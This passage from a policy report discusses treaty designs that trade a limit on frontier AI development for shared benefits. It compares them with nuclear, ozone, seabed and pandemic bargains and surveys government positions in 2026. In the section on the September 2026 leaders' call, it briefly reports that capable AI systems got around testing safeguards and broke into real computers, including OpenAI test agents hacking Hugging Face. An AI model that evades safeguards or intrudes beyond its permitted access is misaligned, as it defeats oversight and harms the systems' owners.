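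*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed plan of this kind. The convention would commit its members to sharing the benefits of AI, reducing AI's global risks and using a legitimate process for decisions that affect everyone. It would set up a conference of all the parties and little else. Countries would then negotiate and sign protocols one at a time. Possible subjects include access to safe AI, the use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and the distribution of income.

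The safety protocol would come first. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Countries could regulate the safest as they liked, while developers and users of the next tier would need a licence that met common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the third tier, and the fourth would fall under the ban on "unacceptable" risk described earlier. Five bodies would run these rules:

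- A council would set the risk thresholds, choose the laboratory's priorities and decide on sanctions.
- A scientific commission would assess the risks.
- An agency would set standards and monitor compliance.
- The laboratory would develop AI for safety research and global benefit.
- An adjudicator would settle disputes.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want decisions about global risks to come from a "globally representative process", but they do not specify the number of seats or how votes would be weighted. They also leave the distribution of income to a later negotiation. They argue that governments can agree on redistribution more easily before anyone knows who will gain, which is a reason not to delay that negotiation too long.

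Poor countries could lose their bargaining power if they accepted the safety protocol first, because frontier states would then have less reason to conclude one on benefits. Poor countries could prevent this by insisting that neither protocol take effect without the other, but that would delay the safety rules, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues consider the most urgent part. A compromise would be to include a fixed minimum payment in the safety protocol and negotiate the rest of the benefits later.

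One binding treaty of this type already exists. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, negotiated a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy. Talks began in spring 2022 and took about two years, and countries outside Europe may join, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Intelsat's founders took about as long to create a working company, counting from the American law that started the process. The European convention lets each party decide how to apply it to private companies, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out, and a convention can attract many signatures quickly if it requires little of its parties.

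### What voice other states would have

In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese vetoes cover more than training runs. On the Executive Council, the two countries would also adopt the budget, approve special inspections, and appoint or dismiss the head of the technical body. That official could change the training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. The drafters expect that other states with power over AI development may join the council.

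The draft has no provision for distributing benefits, so nobody would vote on distribution. If the members added a benefit fund and left the rest unchanged, the fund would fall under the council's budget. Indonesia could speak at a meeting if the council invited it, but either the United States or China could block its grant, for example in a dispute over shipping lanes. The arrangement's one financial advantage for other states is that council members would pay all the regular costs.

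| Design | Members | Votes | Owner of models or revenue | Who enforces the limit | Who divides the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries | Not specified | Not specified | Member governments | The consortium, with no set formula |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Not specified | Mostly the existing developers | A separate organisation | The partnership |
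| Intelsat for AI | Nine founders, then others | By share of ownership, 52% American | The project and its shareholders | The project and its members | The treaty sets shares; the American majority could control payouts |
| Framework convention | Open to all countries | Not specified | Left to protocols | An agency and council | A later protocol |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Open to all countries | American and Chinese consensus | Existing owners | The technical body and members | Nobody |

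Vetoes for the United States and China are easier to defend over the limit on frontier development than over the sharing of benefits. The two countries have most of the large chip clusters, and neither would accept a limit that a majority of smaller states could loosen for its rival. Decisions about which clinics or schools to fund pose no such danger. The two countries could keep their vetoes over thresholds and inspections but have only ordinary votes on the benefits fund.

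One vote per country would give recipients control, but donors would probably contribute less if recipients could outvote them every time. Weighting votes by contribution would instead let donors outvote recipients. Some environmental funds avoid both problems by requiring approval from a majority of donors and a majority of recipients, so neither group can fund a project that most of the other opposes. Deadlock is a risk, so the treaty should let existing programmes continue at the previous year's level until the two groups agree.

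### Bodies that could host a scheme

The United Nations has the widest membership. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can limit training, inspect data centres or oblige anyone to share a model. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the Dialogue produce a single framework agreement with annexes for governments to negotiate, which would bring the Dialogue closer to the plan of Cass-Beggs and colleagues.

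A UN fund for AI was still being planned in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres announced in Shanghai on 17 July that he would soon present recommendations for one and asked governments to support it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He named no sum. An earlier report of his to the General Assembly, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists among the UN's recent steps, considered only voluntary financing. A fund that relied on voluntary contributions would be as insecure as other aid. The UN was further along with training than with funding, since more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training centres for a UN-supported network.

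China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 while warning of an emerging AI "monopoly". It would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, which makes it an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, bringing the total to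 36, according to Fudan University (2026).

The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Little is publicly known about the organisation's budget or voting rules, and a government should learn both before relying on it. Its planned work suits sharing open-weight models and technical training, which Chinese companies and universities can supply. But China is the only frontier state among the signatories named so far. The organisation could distribute Chinese technology without American consent but could not enforce a limit on American companies or collect a levy from them.

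None of these bodies could run a complete arrangement soon. The UN could give a fund broad legitimacy, and the Shanghai organisation could deliver some benefits early. Inspection would need a new agency that both frontier states trusted. A country could belong to all three, which would make it less vulnerable to a dispute with any one of them.

### Whether the enforcer should distribute the benefits

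Conditional sharing would be simpler if a single agency both distributed the benefits and inspected for compliance with the limits. If inspectors found a hidden cluster of 2,000 chips, the same board could halt further chip shipments that day. The agency's records would show where earlier shipments had gone and whether clinics were using them. Small countries could send one delegation instead of two. Countries might also be more welcoming to inspectors from an agency that had just helped equip the local university. The IAEA combines the two roles, inspecting nuclear sites and helping members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

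If one agency both shares AI's benefits and enforces the limits on development, each task could compromise the other. An agency that measures its success by how many countries use its technology has a reason to overlook violations. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s, after critics complained that it put promotion first. An agency that pays for a country's clinics could also use that funding as leverage in disputes unrelated to AI safety.

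The Intelsat-style project has an especially sharp conflict of interest. Its owners would decide whether an outside country was in good standing, and if that country's companies competed with them, they could protect their own sales by finding a violation. MAGIC would have a similar problem, because the laboratory best placed to judge whether a model was safe to share would lose its monopoly on that model by sharing it.

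The two tasks also need different staff and different levels of secrecy. Inspectors must understand chips and protect secrets, and the United States and China would want to control what the inspectors reveal. A benefit fund needs staff who know about clinics, schools and procurement, and it should publish its accounts so that people can spot theft. If one organisation did both, it could easily start keeping its spending secret as well as its inspections, and a deadlock between the frontier states could stop both tasks at once.

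Separate bodies are therefore the better choice, as long as the treaty specifies how a violation affects benefits. The inspection agency would report its findings to an independent adjudicator like the one in Cass-Beggs and colleagues' plan. The adjudicator would have perhaps 30 days to decide whether the country had broken the limit. Meanwhile, the agency could freeze chip deliveries. If the adjudicator found a violation, the fund would have to apply a penalty from a published schedule, starting with cuts to chips and advanced models. The fund could not add its own penalties. Payments for basic health services would continue through local clinics.

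This procedure is slower than a decision by a single board, and a large cluster can reach the draft's ceiling in hours, long before the 30 days are up. But even immediately withholding benefits would not stop a training run already under way. Stopping it would require inspectors at the site or pressure from other governments, and either could begin before the fund decides.

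## How earlier international sharing bargains turned out

Governments have made similar bargains before, in which countries accept restrictions or shared rules in return for technology, money or supplies. Whether countries received the benefits needs to be assessed separately from whether the rules worked, because countries sometimes obey rules for reasons unrelated to the promised benefits and sometimes receive benefits under rules that don't restrain anyone.

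### Peaceful nuclear technology

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a programme called Atoms for Peace to the United Nations. The nuclear powers would spread civilian nuclear technology, and an international agency would hold some of their uranium for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the United States helped dozens of countries build research reactors and train scientists.

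Much of this help came with weak conditions. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in a 1974 nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules.

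The Non-Proliferation Treaty had by then set firmer terms for its members, which did not include India. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members that can help to do so, with regard for the needs of developing areas, but it sets no amount or deadline. Article V also promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The technique never became practical, so there were no benefits to share. A promised share of future AI profits could likewise yield nothing if those profits never materialise.

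The IAEA delivers most of its own help through its technical cooperation programme, which pays for work such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. In the early 2020s, the programme's main fund had a target of roughly €90 million a year. That is about €600,000 for each of nearly 150 countries and territories, or around a fifth of the yearly cost of the thousand-clinic AI scheme described earlier. Contributions to this fund are voluntary, whereas members must pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget. Developing countries have complained for decades that inspections therefore have more secure funding than technical help.

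The Non-Proliferation Treaty's restriction on nuclear weapons has worked much better than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

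Such limited aid can hardly explain why so many countries refrained from building nuclear weapons. American security guarantees and pressure from both superpowers probably mattered more, and many countries did not want a bomb. Finke argues that governments accepted inspections, which involved an unprecedented degree of outside control, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. If governments feared AI as much, modest benefits might be enough to get them to agree to a limit, but the nuclear record gives little reason to think that such benefits would persuade them otherwise.

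Some of the aid may have encouraged weapons programs. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have asked for this help more often, so the aid was not necessarily the cause. Still, the finding adds to the earlier case for sharing medical tools more freely than advanced training methods.

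The suppliers also weakened the link between membership and benefits. In 2008, they exempted India from their ban on civilian nuclear trade with countries that did not accept full inspections. India got many of the commercial benefits of membership without giving up its weapons. An AI coalition would be tempted to make a similar exception if a large country refused to join but remained an attractive customer or ally.

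### The Multilateral Fund and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join without financial help, and their growing refrigerator industries could have cancelled out much of other countries' cuts.

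In 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries would provide $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. In terms of the joining condition set out earlier, the fund increased the benefit of joining, and the trade ban increased the harm from refusing.

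The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up the chemicals. If a refrigerator factory spent $1 million on new equipment and saved $200,000 in running costs, the fund would pay about $800,000. For larger national plans, it releases money in instalments as countries show they have met their targets. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from donors, and uses the double-majority voting described earlier.

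Donors have paid in more than $4 billion since 1991 and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Some of the money now pays for reducing some of the substitutes, which turned out to warm the climate. Every country has joined the protocol, and production and use of the original chemicals have fallen by about 99%. Both the benefit-sharing and the restriction succeeded, and the money clearly helped, since two important countries had made it a condition of joining.

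The restriction on CFCs also had unusual advantages. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling replacements. A refrigerator with a new coolant still kept food cold, so consumers lost almost nothing.

Paying countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol did not remove the need for monitoring. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, although the protocol's fund had paid China to close its CFC factories. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. Researchers could detect this violation by sampling the air in other countries, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

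### Minerals on the deep seabed

In the 1970s, many governments expected companies to start mining metals from the ocean floor within a decade or two. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". Countries may mine there only through an international authority, which would share the revenue with particular regard for developing countries.

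The original terms were generous to developing countries. A mining company had to offer the authority two sites of equal estimated value, and the authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, the mining company had to sell that technology to it on fair commercial terms. The convention also capped production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

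The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Most of the companies able to mine the seabed came from a small group of industrial countries, so the International Seabed Authority risked having rights over an industry whose main companies were from countries that had not joined. In 1994, governments adopted an agreement that removed the compulsory technology sales and the production caps. The Enterprise, the authority's mining arm, would now have to look for technology on the open market or in joint ventures, and the authority could only ask companies and their governments to cooperate. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not.

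By April 2025, more than 30 years after that agreement, nobody had begun commercial mining under the authority, so it had no mining revenue to share. Low metal prices and high costs probably did more than the rules to prevent mining. Developing countries have received some training and have sites reserved for them, but they may need foreign capital to use even those sites. Nauru, for example, sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company to explore one.

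Members have also refrained from commercial mining without the authority's approval, but this is weak evidence that the restriction works, because mining was not yet profitable. A better test began in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters. The Metals Company, which was already working within the authority's system, applied within days. Once the resource looked valuable, both the company and the United States, a powerful non-member, had a way around the restriction.

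The 1994 changes show the risk of making technology transfer compulsory in an AI agreement before the countries that own the technology have agreed to it. A treaty that required American companies to hand over their model weights might look generous to poor countries, but the United States might not sign it. Voluntary transfer can easily fail to happen, however, so recipients might do better to accept a smaller benefit with a fixed amount and date.

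### Influenza viruses and vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples of new influenza viruses, and these often come from countries that cannot afford the vaccines. In 2007, Indonesia refused to share samples of the H5N1 bird-flu virus without a binding agreement on benefits and patents. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* recounts how this refusal led to World Health Organization negotiations that were still deadlocked in 2009. Developing countries wanted the contracts for sharing samples to include benefits, and developed countries generally did not.

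WHO's members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries share samples with a network of laboratories, and companies outside the network sign a contract with WHO to receive them. Under these contracts, vaccine makers typically promise to donate at least 10% of their production in a pandemic or to reserve at least 10% at affordable prices, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. According to *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response*, the contracts are binding, although the framework is not a binding treaty.

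Companies that use the network also make a yearly cash contribution that depends on their sales of seasonal influenza vaccine. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* says the money goes partly to preparation and partly to emergency response. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* says these payments are not obligatory but reports that most manufacturers make them, despite some frustration at how little influence they have over the spending.

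*15 years of PIP implementation* reports that $350 million in cash has been collected so far and 86 countries have been supported, an average of about $4 million per country over the whole period. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. No influenza pandemic has yet tested whether companies will deliver the vaccines while their own governments are demanding them.

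The framework has a gap that matters for AI. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that its contracts cover physical samples but not genetic sequence data, the written-out code of a virus. A company that can make a vaccine from a published sequence may never need a sample, so it may never need to sign a contract. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether WHO has negotiated as strongly for developing countries as they had hoped.

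### COVAX

The influenza framework did not apply to COVID-19. In 2020, Gavi, WHO and the vaccine-development fund CEPI set up COVAX to buy vaccines for many countries at once. Richer participants would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 lower-income economies. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, and to supply every participant with enough for 20% of its population before any received more.

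COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. By its close at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies, and Gavi credits it with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in the lower-income ones. The benefit was large but came late. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

COVAX had rules for sharing its own doses but none to stop participants from buying elsewhere. Rich countries placed large orders directly with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money, and some ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports in spring 2021 when cases surged there. Donated doses later filled part of the gap, but they often arrived at short notice and close to expiry.

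A fund that bought AI services for poor countries could likewise have money but nothing to buy if chips were scarce. Reserving capacity before a shortage would protect recipients better than raising money during one.

### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members tried to correct these failures in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. The agreement extends the influenza bargain to other pathogens ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Countries would share samples and sequence data quickly. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them, at least half of that as a donation.

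The 20% share of production is more precise than anything in the nuclear treaty, and the amount it provides rises automatically as factories expand. But it applies only to manufacturers that take part. Most of the world's people live in developing countries, so 20% of production would still leave many of them dependent on ordinary purchases.

The agreement reflects other lessons from COVAX in weaker language. Governments must "endeavour" to donate products with enough shelf life and in large, predictable volumes, and they must "consider" reserving part of what they buy for countries in need. Technology transfer was the last point in dispute, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), because some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations. The final text promotes transfer "as mutually agreed", so a company can decline, much as under the seabed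 rules after 1994.

The United States took no part in the final talks and would not be bound by the treaty, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. Because of this, the agreement would not directly cover many of the world's largest drug companies, although they could still sign contracts with WHO.

WHO members left the detailed rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex to the Pandemic Agreement. Cullinan explains in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) that countries cannot implement the agreement without the annex. In May 2026, members set May 2027 as the new target for finishing it, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have produced no deal, although negotiators reported considerable progress in November, according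 to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). More rounds will follow from January to March.

Much of the dispute is about when companies must commit to sharing benefits. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025 that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable benefits from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke in September still put contracts first.

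By July, negotiators were considering two models. Under the African countries' plan, countries would keep control of the samples and raw data they provided, and users would accept legal obligations early. The EU's plan would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Buder notes that both plans include binding contracts and identifiers that trace each sample. Cullinan reports that Algeria, speaking for the African group at the November talks, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience".

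James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International doubts that access to pathogens gives developing countries much bargaining power, since companies can often get the same material elsewhere. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) proposes enforcing benefit-sharing when a company seeks approval to sell its product. A government would then not have to prove which sample or sequence the company had used.

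All parts of the system for sharing pathogens and benefits must start at the same time. This keeps developing countries from having to hand over samples and then wait for vaccines, but it has delayed the whole agreement by at least two years. Linking AI safety and benefits protocols in the same way could cause a similar delay.

### What differs for AI

AI is cheaper to share than vaccines because one trained model can serve any number of countries that have the chips to run it, while each vaccine dose protects only one person. But once a model is published, as with a virus sequence, anyone can use it without signing an agreement, so offering access to it no longer gives countries a reason to sign.

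Slow negotiations are also a bigger problem for AI. The ozone fund started more than three years after countries signed the protocol, and the seabed convention took 12 years to come into force. Frontier models can improve greatly within months, so if a treaty guaranteed access to a named model, that model could be outdated by the time countries received it. Negotiators could instead promise access to a model no more than a year behind the best one on sale.

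Governments controlled much of the nuclear technology they shared under Atoms for Peace, but private companies own today's frontier models. A government that promises access to them therefore has to buy it, regulate the companies or persuade them. The influenza framework shows that contracts with companies can raise money steadily, at least on a modest scale. Love's approach could also work for AI, with governments requiring a contribution from any company that wants to sell models in their country. India could probably insist on this alone, but a company might leave a market as small as Malawi's, so smaller countries would have to set the same condition together.

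The ozone bargain's cheap substitutes would be the hardest part to repeat for AI. The Multilateral Fund could calculate the cost of converting a factory, and the factory kept its customers. Specialised medical tools or existing models can replace some uses of a more capable general model, but nobody can calculate what the forbidden model would have been worth. The possible loss is also far larger. Donors have paid about $4 billion into the fund in three decades, which is less than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined monthly revenue at their August 2026 rate. An AI fund could pay for clinics, chips and training, but it could not compensate a country for everything it might have gained from frontier AI.

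### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Many proposals for an international AI agency use the IAEA as a model, which critics think is a mistake. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued this in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published in 2023 by the British research institute Chatham House. One common objection is that nuclear inspectors look for a few rare materials that every bomb needs, whereas AI is software with thousands of ordinary uses. Another is that governments negotiated the treaty after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions.

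Belfield answers the first objection by comparing chips, not software, with nuclear material. Chip supply is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each kind of product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking rely on only one to three. This is a good reply as far as new chips are concerned.

But Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could train models across many small sites. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If that amount fell by a factor of six each year, as the computing needed for a given AI capability recently has, about 116 grams would be enough after three years. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for the first years of a limit than for a permanent one.

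On the second objection, Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a limit would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He points to a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, but the signatories were mainly scientists and company leaders, and governments may not share their view. The assumption is reasonable for a government that has already decided to negotiate, but it is not evidence that enough governments will.

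### Results of the six arrangements

The table treats the influenza framework and the Pandemic Agreement separately.

| Case | Benefits delivered | Did the restriction or shared rules work? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Some, including roughly €90 million a year in IAEA aid | Mostly; nine countries have nuclear weapons | Security interests mattered more than aid |
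| Multilateral Fund | Yes, more than $4 billion | Yes, with some cheating | Cheap substitutes, reliable funding and a trade ban |
| Deep-seabed regime | Training and reserved sites, but no mining revenue by April 2025 | Largely untested until 2025 | Mining was unprofitable and the United States stayed out |
| Influenza framework | $350 million in cash; vaccine promises untested | Partly; contracts do not cover sequence data | Companies needed the samples |
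| COVAX | Nearly two billion doses, about half after the deadline | No; nothing prevented rich countries from buying first | Late funding and export restrictions |
| Pandemic Agreement | None yet | Not yet in operation | No deal on the annex |

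## What governments want

The ozone fund succeeded partly because China and India had made money a condition of joining the Montreal Protocol. Governments have not yet said what they would want in return for accepting a limit on frontier AI development, because neither frontier state has offered such a deal. Governments' declarations and speeches, many from September 2026, give some idea of what they would ask for.

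### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September, the President of Finland's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories wrote that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computers. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

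They ask companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, tell each other about serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

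Under the signatories' plan, governments would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but they would not require its developer to halt training while they talked. President Alexander Stubb of Finland told the UN General Assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, goes much further. His *Statement* (2026) asks every country to license AI systems before development, shut unsafe companies out of its market, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Even so, an institution that could verify what developers do would provide much of what is needed to limit development.

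On benefits, the leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". This aim is modest because it would leave the present gap in place, and their call doesn't mention money, chips or models. Meeting the aim may still require some action, because the gap in AI use has been growing in percentage points.

Five of the 20 countries are developing ones: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also signed. The United States and China did not, and India, Brazil, France, Britain and Japan were not on the original list, which remains open to new signatories. South Africa and the UAE also belong to BRICS, which includes China and Russia, and Kazakhstan joined the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization in July. These governments apparently see no need to choose between safety rules backed by Europe and technology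 from China.

Most signatories have no frontier developer, so a limit would do them little harm beyond slowing improvement in the models they buy. It would also make them safer and give their own companies more time to catch up. They cannot stop a training run in California, but some of them have leverage because they make parts that chip factories need.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went a little further in his farewell address to the General Assembly on 22 September, asking countries to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". This cautious wording stops short of calling for a slowdown. He also proposed a risk-management framework with independent oversight, and compared the task to how Cold War rivals managed the nuclear danger.

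Ahead of the General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries took part, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). If he is right, a limit on frontier development needs the consent of many governments, and each can ask for something in return. In Shanghai in July, he said that developing countries should be able to build AI with their own data, languages and experts, Global Issues reports. His term ends on 31 December, and his successor may have other priorities.

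### BRICS and the regional groups

In the New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026, BRICS leaders describe AI as an immense opportunity for growth and sustainable development "for all", according to Guangming Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). They also call for developing countries, especially the least developed, to have a greater part in global decisions (BRICS, 2026). The group includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) contrasts BRICS optimism about AI with Western fears and attributes the optimism to a hope of skipping whole stages of technology.

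BRICS set out its more detailed position in July 2025, when its leaders signed a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. The leaders hold that all countries, whatever their stage of development, have the right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it, according to D'Auria's summary for the Brazilian presidency. *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*, in The Guardian (Nigeria), reports that they also support research capacity and "technological autonomy" in every country. BRICS asks for equitable access to data for developing countries, within privacy law.

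BRICS foreign ministers addressed access to AI again in May 2026, stressing cooperation to make AI resources easier to obtain, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. In October, members of the BRICS parliaments backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

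The members disagree about regulation. In his General Assembly speech, President Lula of Brazil called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. According to Xinhua, Russia's delegate told the Security Council the next day that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue should rest on consensus. A binding limit with foreign inspectors would fit Lula's position much better than Russia's.

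African governments have mainly asked for investment. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy treats AI as a means of development, and in Kigali in April 2025 African governments proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, about $40 per person on the continent, financed by public, private and charitable money. In South-East Asia, ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary and aimed mostly at companies that use AI.

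The United States and China, the two frontier states, will sign a declaration about sharing AI's benefits if it doesn't bind them. The National (2026) reports that both were among the 86 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact at India's AI summit in February. The Indian government said the declaration aimed to share AI's benefits equitably. According to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, affordable systems may widen access and speed up local innovation. The declaration's charter on access to basic AI resources is "voluntary and non-binding", as quoted in Lokmat Times.

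| Text | United States | China | On risk | On benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS statement on AI governance, July 2025 | Outside the group | Signed | UN-centred governance | Right of all countries to develop and use AI |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Secure and trusted AI | Voluntary charter on access |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Testing, verification and thresholds | No wider gap between countries |

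A limit combined with sharing would affect some developing countries differently from others. India's large software industry would miss out on better foreign models, and the country, which wants to build its own models, might later have to give up frontier development. But it could gain chips, training and time to catch up. India could seriously weaken an agreement by staying out, because it has the engineers to become a frontier developer and enough customers to attract investment.

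A low-income country such as Malawi would lose little from limits on frontier AI development, because it could afford little of that development anyway. Sharing the benefits of AI could give it working clinics and schools, but it has almost no power to block an agreement on its own. If sharing depends on bargaining power, India will get most of the benefits. Poorer countries would do better to negotiate as a group, as African governments have done at the World Health Organization.

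### The United States

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any attempt "to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He called AI bigger than the industrial revolution and said that he would not stifle it and that the Department of Justice would watch it, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause.

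The Trump administration wants other countries to use American AI. In July 2025, the president ordered the Commerce Department to create an export programme for complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and federal agencies can support them with loans and guarantees. The order's stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

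Export promotion can put useful technology in a hospital or tax office sooner than a treaty would. But the buyer pays, depends on American suppliers, and receives no share of the profits. Export promotion also conflicts with the chip rule of November 2026, which restricts chip sales to promising markets such as Brazil and Indonesia.

Sharing would be the easier half of a bargain for Washington, because subsidised hosted access and cloud credits would bring customers to American companies. A limit on frontier development would be harder to accept, because American developers would give up the prospect of a longer lead and investors would give up growth they have already paid for. In return, the country would gain protection from dangerous systems, including American ones, and its inspectors could enter Chinese data centres.

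No limit on frontier development can work without the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. It can also veto a Security Council resolution and block consensus in the G20. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "AI for good" to be the main theme and wants a single set of global principles and standards. He will need the United States to agree, and it is more likely to accept standards that help companies sell abroad than a limit on training.

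### China

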